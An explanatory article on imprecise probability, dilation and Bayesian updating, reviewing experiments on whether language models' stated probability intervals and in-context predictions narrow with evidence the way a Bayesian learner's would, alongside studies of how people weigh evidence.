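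If beliefs dilate, people who dislike unknown odds should value the bet less after either message and should pay to avoid the message. People who like unknown odds should do the reverse. The economists classified each student by comparing the values the student put on a bet on this urn and a bet on an urn of unknown composition. They excluded two students who repeatedly gave nonsensical answers, such as preferring a chance of winning $20 to a certain $20.

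| Attitude to unknown odds | Students | Value fell after the message | No change | Value rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most of the averse students did not react, contrary to the prediction. About half of them valued the message at zero, and 37% preferred not to have it. The seeking students reacted as predicted, with a median rise of $1, but most of them also valued the message at zero.

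The result for the averse students is more reliable. The economists used each student's valuation of the bet without a message both to classify the student and to measure their reaction. Random error in that valuation would make averse students' values appear to fall and seeking students' values appear to rise, so it could have exaggerated the reaction of the 17 seeking students. But it can't explain why most averse students showed no drop.

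Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the students may have followed a different updating rule. One candidate is Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, under which people choose the best plan before the message arrives and then stick to it, much like committing in advance to the bet on black. Its drawback is that choices depend on what would have happened after messages that never came. Another possibility is that people ignore a message when it would only hurt them. The averse students did not ignore every message. When the urn's composition was also unknown, 34% of them valued the bet more after the message and 17% valued it less.

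In that version, a message can widen or narrow the interval, so the theory makes no general prediction. Suppose one distribution gives red a 0.2 chance and the message a 0.8 chance of being true, and another swaps those two probabilities. The interval for red starts at 0.2–0.8. The message "red" narrows it to exactly 0.5, while the message "blue" would instead widen it to 0.06–0.94.

### Judging a reasoner's intervals

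The experiment measures how people update, so it can't determine whether a wider interval is a mistake. It is a mistake only relative to a particular credal set, updating rule and assumption about how the evidence depends on the event. With the two coins, someone who knows that both are fair and independent should stay at 0.5 after hearing that they match. If all she knows about Y is that its chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.9, the generalized Bayes rule gives an interval of 0.1–0.9. If she also doesn't know whether one toss affects the other, the rule gives 0–1. A test that doesn't specify these conditions provides no basis for marking any of the three answers wrong.

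Some errors don't depend on these choices. Anyone who accepts that the coins match must give heads on X and heads on Y the same interval, so giving 0.5 for one and 0.1–0.9 for the other is a mistake. An interval that rises above its old upper limit after every possible result is also a mistake, because anyone who bets according to it is sure to lose.

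## Whether the probability intervals that models state become narrower

Language models will state a lower and an upper probability when asked. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, tested whether the gap between the two shrinks as more examples are added to the prompt. The gap shrank for GPT-5-mini, while the model's ordinary stated uncertainty did not fall. This is the most direct evidence on the question so far, but it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

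### Asking for an interval

The prompt lists the candidate answers and asks for a lower and an upper probability for each. The lower probability is the smallest the model considers plausible, and the upper probability is the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not sum to more than 1. If they do, a program repeats the request.

This check catches only some incoherent replies. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the model gives each an interval from 0.1 to 0.2. The lower probabilities sum to 0.3, so the reply passes. But no probability distribution fits it, because three probabilities of at most 0.2 can't sum to 1. Yang and colleagues know that the upper probabilities should sum to at least 1, but they don't enforce this because their summary score uses only the lower probabilities.

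The score for a question with candidate answers y is

1 − Σ L(y)

For a coin known to be fair, the lower probabilities of heads and tails are both 0.5, so the score is 0. For a completely unknown coin, both are 0, so the score is 1. The score is a substitute for the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any set of answers. Computing that gap exactly requires checking every set, and the number of sets doubles with each added answer.

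For coherent probabilities, the score is never below the exact measure, but it can be far above it because it ignores the upper probabilities. If a model gives each of three answers an interval of 0–0.4, the score is 1, the maximum. Any two of the answers have a combined probability of at most 0.8, so the third must have at least 0.2. Each interval therefore narrows to 0.2–0.4, and the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any set of answers is 0.2.

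The score also doesn't depend on which answer the evidence favors. If a document changed the lower probabilities of two answers from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.6, the score would stay at 0.2. For open-ended questions, the model first writes its own list of candidate answers, and any probability belonging to an answer not on the list counts as imprecision.

A more basic limitation is that the model produces the intervals itself, and nothing in the procedure requires it to derive them from a credal set that it updates by a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues assume that stated uncertainty is approximately rational, and they say that nobody can fully verify this assumption.

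### The letter puzzle

In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule from examples of words before and after a transformation. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Each letter of the output also has a fixed chance of appearing in lower case. The model saw up to 80 examples and then transformed a new word. Yang and colleagues used five sets of examples and five random seeds, for 25 runs per setting. They ignored capitalization when marking the answers.

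The number of examples controls the reducible uncertainty, because more examples make the rule easier to find. The chance of a lower-case letter controls the irreducible uncertainty, because no number of examples makes it possible to predict which letters will be in lower case. Yang and colleagues measured uncertainty about the model's answer using the width of the interval for that answer instead of the summary score.

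With the noise fixed at 0.25, the interval width fell closely in line with the error rate as examples accumulated. The ordinary score, which is 1 minus the model's stated confidence, did not fall as the model made fewer errors. Yang and colleagues describe this score as high and flat in their introduction, but as increasing in the caption to the results.

Part of that failure may come from how the answers were marked. For a four-letter word with noise of 0.25, the most likely output is the one entirely in capitals, which has a probability of 0.75⁴, or 0.32. A model that knew the rule perfectly should therefore be 68% unsure of the exact output, even though its error rate would be zero if capitalization were ignored. The second experiment is consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues kept 80 examples in the prompt and raised the noise from 0 to 0.5, the ordinary score rose almost linearly,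 as expected if the model counted capitalization as part of the answer. But the marking doesn't fully explain a flat score, because a model that starts with no idea of the rule should be almost certain of being wrong, and learning the rule should still lower its uncertainty to 68%.

The interval widths barely changed as the noise rose. A width that falls with more examples but barely changes with noise behaves as a measure of reducible uncertainty should. Both experiments are needed to show this, because a width that tracked total uncertainty would also fall with more examples, and a width that never changed would also stay the same as the noise rose.

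The experiment doesn't show that the intervals narrowed by the right amount. Someone who knew the rule was a letter shift followed by a rotation of the word could usually work out the size of each from a single example. The errors that GPT-5-mini made after many examples therefore reflect difficulty in finding the rule, not a lack of evidence. The width of the intervals followed the model's own success rate. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust an answer, but matching the success rate is a different standard from matching the correct posterior.

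Yang and colleagues also tried two other scores. The first is the range of probabilities the model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. For the second, they ask the model how possible each answer is, without requiring the numbers to sum to 1, and measure how close the second-highest number is to the highest. Both scores fell as examples accumulated, although the possibility score also changed somewhat with the noise. They matched the shape of the error curve better than its size. The repeated-question score stayed roughly between 0.50 and 0.65, while the error rate ranged from about 0.5 to 0.1. For comparison, 80 coin tosses would narrow the interval in Walley's model with s = 2 to a width of 0.02.

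In ordinary question answering, stated intervals sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The table gives the AUROC for this separation on questions with a single correct answer. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and the other two question sets are open-ended.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Stated intervals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 |
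| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 |

The intervals helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro and made almost no difference with GPT-5. These results show that the intervals carry some information about correctness, but not that they respond to evidence, because the tests didn't vary the evidence.

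### Intervals from disagreement

A researcher can also build a credal set from several models' ordinary probabilities, without asking any model for an interval. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano for probabilities on the letter puzzle and took the lowest and highest as the limits. The width of this interval separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the average of the three probabilities did. That comparison didn't vary the number of examples, so it doesn't test whether the interval narrows as examples are added.

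An interval that runs from the lowest to the highest of several stated probabilities tends to be wider when it includes more of them, because an extra probability can widen the range but never narrow it. If repeated answers vary randomly around one value with a standard deviation of 0.1, five answers span 0.23 on average and twenty span 0.37. To measure the effect of evidence, researchers must therefore keep the number of models or samples fixed.

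Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built credal sets from five versions of the same model. Each version has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, the parts of the model they modify and the sample of data they were trained on. The lower and upper probabilities of an answer are the lowest and highest that any version gives it. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers it has not ruled out.

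They tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the system committed to an answer on 31–48% of questions, depending on the model. When they replaced the passage with a wrong one, that share fell to 4–8%. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of change lowered the share from 87–92% to 65–71%. The commitments depend heavily on the evidence in the prompt, but the main experiments compare right evidence with wrong evidence and don't measure how the intervals change as relevant context accumulates.

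Part of the widening on CoQA also comes from how the system calculates the intervals, rather than from disagreement between the versions. For open-ended questions, the system writes out only the most likely answers and adds the leftover probability to the upper limit of every answer. Suppose all five versions give one answer a probability of 0.4 and spread the other 0.6 over answers that the system never writes out. The interval for that answer is then 0.4–1, although the versions agree completely. Manchingal and colleagues attribute the drop in commitment mainly to this leftover probability. A wrong passage spread each version's probability over many answers, which would widen the intervals even if the uncertainty were irreducible.

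Differences in formatting can also keep versions of a system in disagreement after they receive the evidence. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer to a trivia question, the system almost never settled on a first token, because one version began its answers in lower case and the others used capitals. An interval for the first token therefore could not reflect the evidence. Comparing whole answers by meaning reduced this problem, and the answers that the system then settled on were usually right, but formatting differences still kept it from settling on some answers.

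Agreement among the five versions is limited as a sign of knowledge, because they share the same underlying model and can share its mistakes. Their disagreement also reflects different ways of fitting the training data, so evidence in the prompt narrows it only by making those differences unimportant. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, train a single model to assign belief to groups of tokens as well as to individual ones. If the model puts all its belief on the pair "baseball or basketball" and none on either word alone, each word has a probability interval of 0–1. The researchers intend the interval's width to reflect the size and diversity of the training data, so it too measures only indirectly what the prompt has settled.

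### Intervals from relative likelihood

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) derives probability intervals from one trained model by shifting its predictions as far as an acceptable fit to labeled examples allows. The method adds a constant t to the model's raw score for one class, which multiplies the odds of that class by eᵗ in every prediction. It finds the smallest and largest t for which the likelihood of the labeled examples stays above a fraction α of its original value. Adding each of these two constants to the class's score in a new case gives the lower and upper probability of the class.

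The method forces the intervals to narrow as that set of examples grows. Suppose there are two classes, half of the n examples belong to each, and the model gives every example a probability of 0.5. The limits are then the two solutions of

cosh(t/2) = α^(−1/n)

With α = 0.8, the interval for a new case with a predicted probability of 0.5 is 0.43–0.57 for 20 examples and 0.46–0.54 for 80, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the width. This follows from the definition, because the loss in likelihood compounds with each example. Narrowing of this kind would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned anything.

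Hofman and colleagues applied the method to TabPFN, a model for tabular data that learns from labeled rows in its context without changing its weights. They used the intervals to choose which rows to label and add next, and compared the model's performance with its performance when rows were chosen at random. Their main results show how performance, rather than interval width, changes as the context grows. The method also needs access to the model's raw scores.

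### What a test of dilation would look like

In all these experiments, a narrower interval counts as the right response to good evidence. But under the generalized Bayes rule, evidence that causes dilation should widen the interval, and no published study appears to have tested whether language models respond that way. The two-coin example could be used to test this with small changes.

An experimenter would tell the model that coin X is fair, that coin Y has an unknown chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the tosses are independent, then ask for lower and upper probabilities of heads on each coin. The experimenter would then add a reliable report that the coins matched in one conversation, and that they didn't in another, and ask for the probabilities again. Both reports are necessary because dilation requires the interval to widen whichever report the model receives.

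This version can't distinguish all the updating rules. A match has a probability of 0.5 under every distribution, so Dempster's rule and the geometric rule divide by the same number as the generalized Bayes rule and give the same interval. Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that the same thing happens in their experiment under maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the message its highest probability (here, all of them).

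A second version would leave out the limits on Y and the statement that the tosses are independent. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* works through this case with a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under Dempster's rule, the probability of heads stays at 0.5, and the probability that the boxer won changes from the interval 0–1 to exactly 0.5. The table shows the answers for heads that each way of updating predicts. These answers are the same after either report.

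| Way of updating | X, independent coins | Y, independent coins | X, unknown link | Y, unknown link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric rule | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ignore the report | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5 | 0–1 |
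| One symmetrical prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that answered 0.5 throughout the second version could be following Dempster's rule or using a single prior. Its answer for Y before the report would show which, because only a model with a single prior would already have given 0.5.

The test needs controls because the interval for X starts with a width of zero, so random variation in the model's numbers can only widen it. A general tendency to hedge when the prompt gets longer could also widen it. One control would replace the report with an irrelevant one, such as whether two other coins matched. Another would state that Y has a 0.7 chance of heads. The probability for X should then move to exactly 0.7 after a match and 0.3 after a mismatch. A model that gets these values wrong has trouble with the report itself, not with imprecision.

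Models may also have seen the two-coin example in training and could repeat the published answer. A researcher could disguise the problem by using another case from *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, in which a clinical trial randomly gives one of two treatments to one patient and the other to a second. If only the treatments matter, each patient has a 0.5 chance of improving more. For someone who has no idea which treatment is better, learning who got which treatment widens that probability from 0.5 to the interval 0–1.

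The score that Yang and colleagues use would rise under dilation. For X, it would start at 0 and rise to 0.8 after either report, because the lower probabilities of heads and tails would both be 0.1. An evaluation that rewarded falling scores would therefore penalize a model for following the generalized Bayes rule.

Adding tosses of Y to the first version, without the limits on Y's chance of heads, would test narrowing and dilation together, because seeing those tosses reduces dilation. In Walley's model with s = 2, a match on the next toss widens the interval for X to 0–1 if the prompt contains no earlier tosses of Y, but only to 0.40–0.60 if it contains eight, four of them heads. If an AI model used the tosses properly, a match would widen its interval for X less as more tosses were added, whatever the interval's starting width.

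## Predictions from in-context examples compared with Bayesian learning

A model's uncertainty appears in its token probabilities as well as in the intervals it states. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 the now popular hypothesis that token probabilities follow Bayes' rule when a prompt contains examples. In their account, text comes from many hidden sources, such as different topics or tasks. A model trained to predict the text has to infer the source from the words so far, and it later infers the source of a prompt's examples in the same way. They proved this for an idealized model that had perfectly learned text from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose unseen state affects each token.

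If the hypothesis is true, reducible uncertainty should shrink at a known rate. In most standard statistical problems, its standard deviation eventually falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

### A test that works for any prior

Language models have no stated prior, so a mismatch with one Bayesian answer could just mean that the model started from a different prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this problem by testing for a property that all the candidate priors share. If a coin's bias is fixed and its tosses are independent, two heads and a tail are equally probable in any order, whatever the prior over the bias. A model whose predictions depend on the order therefore matches no such prior. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when their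 order doesn't affect their probability, and a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that anyone who treats an endless series of tosses this way makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learner with some prior over the bias.

Exchangeable predictions also satisfy the martingale property, which can be tested using only the model's own output. The researcher gives the model some coin tosses and has it generate more. The generated tosses contain no new information, so they shouldn't change the model's predictions on average. For example, a learner with a uniform prior who has seen seven heads in ten tosses gives heads a probability of 0.667. Generating a head raises this to 0.692, and generating a tail lowers it to 0.615. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.667.

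Generated tosses also show reducible uncertainty, which a single prediction does not. The same learner gives two heads in a row a probability of 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.462. If the chance of heads were known to be 0.667, the probability would be 0.667², or 0.444. The difference of 0.017 equals the variance of the learner's belief about the chance of heads.

### What the 2024 tests found

Falck and colleagues tested language models on tosses of coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and patient records written in words, in which a fever raised the chance of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7. They stated in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old by now. For the coins, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 tosses,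 and each model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the original series.

One check compared the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation. Another compared how closely each generated value was related to the next value and to later ones. For a Bayesian learner, both differences should average zero. The researchers counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the range containing 95% of a simulated Bayesian learner's results. The learner's prior barely affected this range.

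Most models passed with short continuations of coin tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with long continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many tosses as they had seen, their output drifted steadily toward one side of the coin.

Long continuations are a hard test because one error can disrupt everything after it. A model with a 1% chance of error at each toss will make at least one error in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. For this reason, Falck and colleagues put more weight on short continuations and removed outliers.

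The models did worse on the other data. Given 100 numbers with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 was too certain to be a Bayesian learner with any prior. Its generated numbers had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian learner's predictions must have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the data's variance of 1. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the martingale property.

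The researchers also tested whether reducible uncertainty falls with sample size. They calculated the share of heads in each continuation of a fair coin's tosses, then measured how much this share varied between continuations. The variation should shrink as the prompt includes more tosses. It shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3, but more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few tosses, as its variation was too small. A strong prior near the true bias could explain this, but it would also have kept the variation small with many tosses, when GPT-3.5's variation was too large.

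Matching the Bayesian rate is weaker evidence for Bayesian learning than missing it is against, because most of the variation in a short continuation is chance. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the share of heads in 50 generated tosses has a variance of 0.0074 for a learner with a uniform prior and 0.0050 for a model certain that the coin is fair. Both variances fall at the same rate as the numbers of observed and generated tosses grow together, so a model with no reducible uncertainty could show the Bayesian rate.

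GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models trained to follow instructions, generally did worst, so Falck and colleagues suspect that this training makes models less Bayesian. But after they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 series of tosses from coins with random biases, it followed the martingale property more closely, though it still failed some checks.

### Tosses that models discount

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favorable conclusion with small open models. With no tosses in the prompt, every model favored heads. Stating the coin's bias hardly helped. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever percentage the prompt stated, and instruction-trained versions did only slightly better, mainly for coins that always land the same way. Including example tosses in the prompt helped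 much more. Three tosses markedly improved the predictions, and more improved them further, although some error remained after 100. In one family of models, increasing the size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made no clear difference.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from bad priors, not bad updating, but another of their results casts doubt on this. They showed the models 50 tosses of a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 0.25 chance, and fitted a discount factor γ to the models' predictions. Each new toss multiplies the counts of earlier heads and tails by γ and adds 1 to the count for its own side. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. With a smaller γ, older tosses count for less, and all past tosses together never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) tosses. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted values.

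| Model | Fitted γ | Most that past tosses can count for | A prediction of 0.50 after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 tosses | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.56 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.77 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
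| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.85 |

With the uniform prior in the earlier example, by contrast, one more head after 100 tosses moved the prediction only to 0.505. It was sensible to give earlier tosses somewhat less weight in this case because the coin did change halfway through. But someone who suspected a single change in 100 tosses would still rely on far more than the last two.

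A model that discounts like this would pass both martingale checks. From 0.50, Llama 3.1's prediction moves to 0.56 after a head and 0.44 after a tail, which still average 0.50. But its predictions keep moving by that much however many tosses it has seen, so its reducible uncertainty never shrinks. Only a check on order or on the spread of continuations would detect this. Discounting may be one reason the spread fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

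*BayesBench* (2026) found a different error when it gave models 100 tosses, one per turn, and compared their predictions with Bayesian predictions from a uniform prior. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 1. The larger models were thus removing uncertainty about the next toss that would remain however many earlier tosses they saw.

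### Answers that drift and then settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale property to ordinary multiple-choice questions because people rarely ask a chatbot to continue a series of coin tosses. They had a model answer the same question many times in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers, and they recorded its probabilities for the options each time. The model's own answers are not evidence, so these probabilities shouldn't change on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

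Two methods reduced the early drift. One added a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately to the prompt. The other fine-tuned the model so that its predictions for early answers matched those for later ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of right answers.

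| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model's answers settled on something much worse than the answer it gave when asked once. Kim and colleagues suggest that answers settle because the model learns from the earlier ones how uncertain it is. A few unlucky early answers could also have this effect if the model tends to repeat itself. Seeds restored accuracy and reduced drift, but they made calibration worse on these questions. Fine-tuning combined with seeds gave better calibration than asking once on all three sets of questions. Kim and colleagues accept that coherent beliefs need not be calibrated, since a model can be consistently overconfident.

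### Networks trained to imitate Bayesian learning

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial data from a prior they had chosen. Language models, by contrast, learn from text whose hidden sources nobody can list. The training program draws a task at random from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides one outcome, and adjusts the network to predict that outcome from the rest of the dataset. It repeats this with many new tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network makes predictions for a new dataset in a single pass. The researchers call this a prior-data fitted network, and TabPFN, the tabular model mentioned earlier, is one.

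The training penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the hidden outcome. If p is the correct Bayesian prediction given the rest of the data, the average penalty over all tasks that could have produced that data is

E[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the correct prediction, which the network can't affect. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. So the penalty is lowest when the network is exactly as uncertain as a Bayesian learner would be. For example, if the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, two-thirds of the training series that begin with seven heads in ten tosses continue with a head. Any prediction other than two-thirds therefore has a higher average penalty, whether it is too confident or too cautious. Training on series of different lengths teaches the network how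 fast to narrow its predictions.

The argument applies to any network, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the best predictions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how close small networks get to them. In one task, the network was given pairs from a hidden one-to-one matching of 20 symbols. Each pair rules out one possible partner for the remaining symbols, so the correct entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two partners are left. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, barely reduced its uncertainty.

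Accuracy can fall on series longer than those in training. In a task with a changing hidden state, a transformer trained on 20 observations had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50. The error at 50 was hundreds of times larger but still small, and it grew smoothly, which suggests that the network had learned a general updating procedure.

Other failures are more serious. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), Dalal, Misra and Parekh had networks infer what kind of rule links pairs of symbols. With 16 symbols arranged in a circle, the rule either shifts every symbol by the same number of places or matches the symbols arbitrarily. The first pair fits both kinds of rule. A second pair with the same shift is certain under a shift rule but has a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary matching, so even odds become 15 to 1 in favor of a shift.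 After three pairs with the same shift, the entropy of the next answer should be 0.06 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a matching known to be arbitrary.

A small transformer learned this task to within 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. When the symbols' places on the circle changed with every series, and a key at the start gave the new arrangement, the average error was 1.28 bits. A network 112 times larger also failed. The best possible predictions were the same in both versions, but the networks learned to make them only with ordinary numbers. Leading commercial models' predictions moved in the right direction on these tasks, but their errors were roughly 55 times those of a small network trained for the purpose. This figure is approximate because the researchers could see only the commercial models' five most likely tokens.

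A well-trained network can still have the wrong prior for the data it receives. Besides the overconfident model mentioned earlier, Jesson and colleagues show a model suited to curves that was much too uncertain about a straight line. They propose checking for such mismatches by having a model generate data from the examples in its prompt, then comparing how well it predicts that data with how well it predicts real data it hasn't seen. If it predicts the real data much worse, there is little reason to trust its confidence.

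### What a failed test costs in practice

The networks that Müller and colleagues built receive no information about the order of the examples, so reordering the examples can't affect their predictions. Language models need that information to read text. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object that failing an exchangeability or martingale test therefore says little about how well a model predicts. They propose measuring the cost of the failure in log loss, the same penalty used in training. For a Bayesian prediction b and a model's prediction q given the examples in one particular order, the average cost over orders is

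E[KL(b ‖ q)] = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

q̄ is the model's prediction averaged over all the orders, and J is the extra loss from using a single order, which is never negative.

After 256 tosses, the open model Qwen2.5 7B had a log loss 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian answer, and the 14B version's was 0.011 bits higher. Averaging each model's predictions over different orders of the tosses reduced these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, so most of the gap came from the order. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21. The same change made predictions much worse in a task where the first example had a special role.

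The averaged predictions were also suitably cautious when there was little evidence. After four observations of a process with four possible symbols, Qwen kept some probability for symbols it hadn't seen, whereas copying the observed frequencies would nearly always give at least one symbol a probability of zero. The gap between its predictions and the Bayesian answer shrank from 0.12–0.13 bits after four observations to 0.005 bits after 256. In a task with numbers on a line, its predictions tended to be more spread out where a Bayesian learner would be less certain, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

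Sensitivity to order hurts predictions more on some tasks than on others. For exam questions with eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders improved the log loss by only 0.002 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). For questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, it improved the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama 3.1.

The objection is right that an inexact Bayesian can still predict well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly follows it. But a model can leave much of the evidence from coin tosses unused and still have only slightly higher log loss. After n tosses, an ideal learner's log loss is about 0.72/n bits higher than that of someone who knows the coin's bias, or about 0.003 bits higher after 256 tosses. Qwen 7B's loss is 0.020 bits higher than the ideal learner's, which puts it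 0.023 bits above that of someone who knows the bias. An ideal learner would reach that level after only about 32 tosses.

Log loss is also insensitive to errors in reducible uncertainty, which matter more for decisions about groups. Suppose a drug has worked for 25 of the first 50 patients in a trial, and whether the trial continues could depend on the chance that it will work for at least 30 of the next 50. Bayesian updating from a uniform prior gives a chance of about 0.18, while a model that treats the success rate as known to be one half gives about 0.10. The two agree on the next patient, and over the next 50 the second model's log loss is worse by an average of only 0.004 bits per patient, a fifth of Qwen 7B's gap on the coin tosses.

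## How much evidence a model's belief is worth

With a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Another head then raises the prediction to 0.60 for the coin tossed twice, but only to 0.51 for the coin tossed forty times. The two cases differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes called weight in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of a book first published in 1921. A claim's probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how much the distinction mattered, and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases.

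The weight of evidence from coin tosses is easy to measure because the tosses can be counted, but there is no accepted measure for evidence in general. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight by how imprecise the probability is. Walley's intervals for the coin would fit this proposal, since they narrow with every toss. Peden uses the measure to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which a huge number of tosses leaves the probability of heads at one half and so seems irrelevant to it.

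### How people weigh evidence

The psychologists Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992, studied why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. They proposed that confidence depends more on the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, than on its weight. A draft in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) describes one of their experiments. Sixteen Stanford students considered a coin that lands on one side three times in five when spun, without knowing which side. After seeing the results of some spins, they estimated the probability that the coin favored heads.

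Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Every sample in the table has five more heads than tails, which makes the correct probability 0.88 each time.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 19 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

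The students' confidence fell as the share of heads fell, even though the larger samples made up for the lower share. If the share of heads stays the same, a sample eight times as large should make the logarithm of the odds eight times as large. The curve that best fitted the students' answers implies an increase of only about 40%.

Later research gives clearer evidence that people neglect sample size than that they are overconfident. Benjamin (2019) reports in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* that people usually infer too little even from small samples. In 2015, Antoniou and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with fuller financial incentives, corrected for attitudes to risk, and found that people inferred too little at every sample size.

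### Measuring weight in language models

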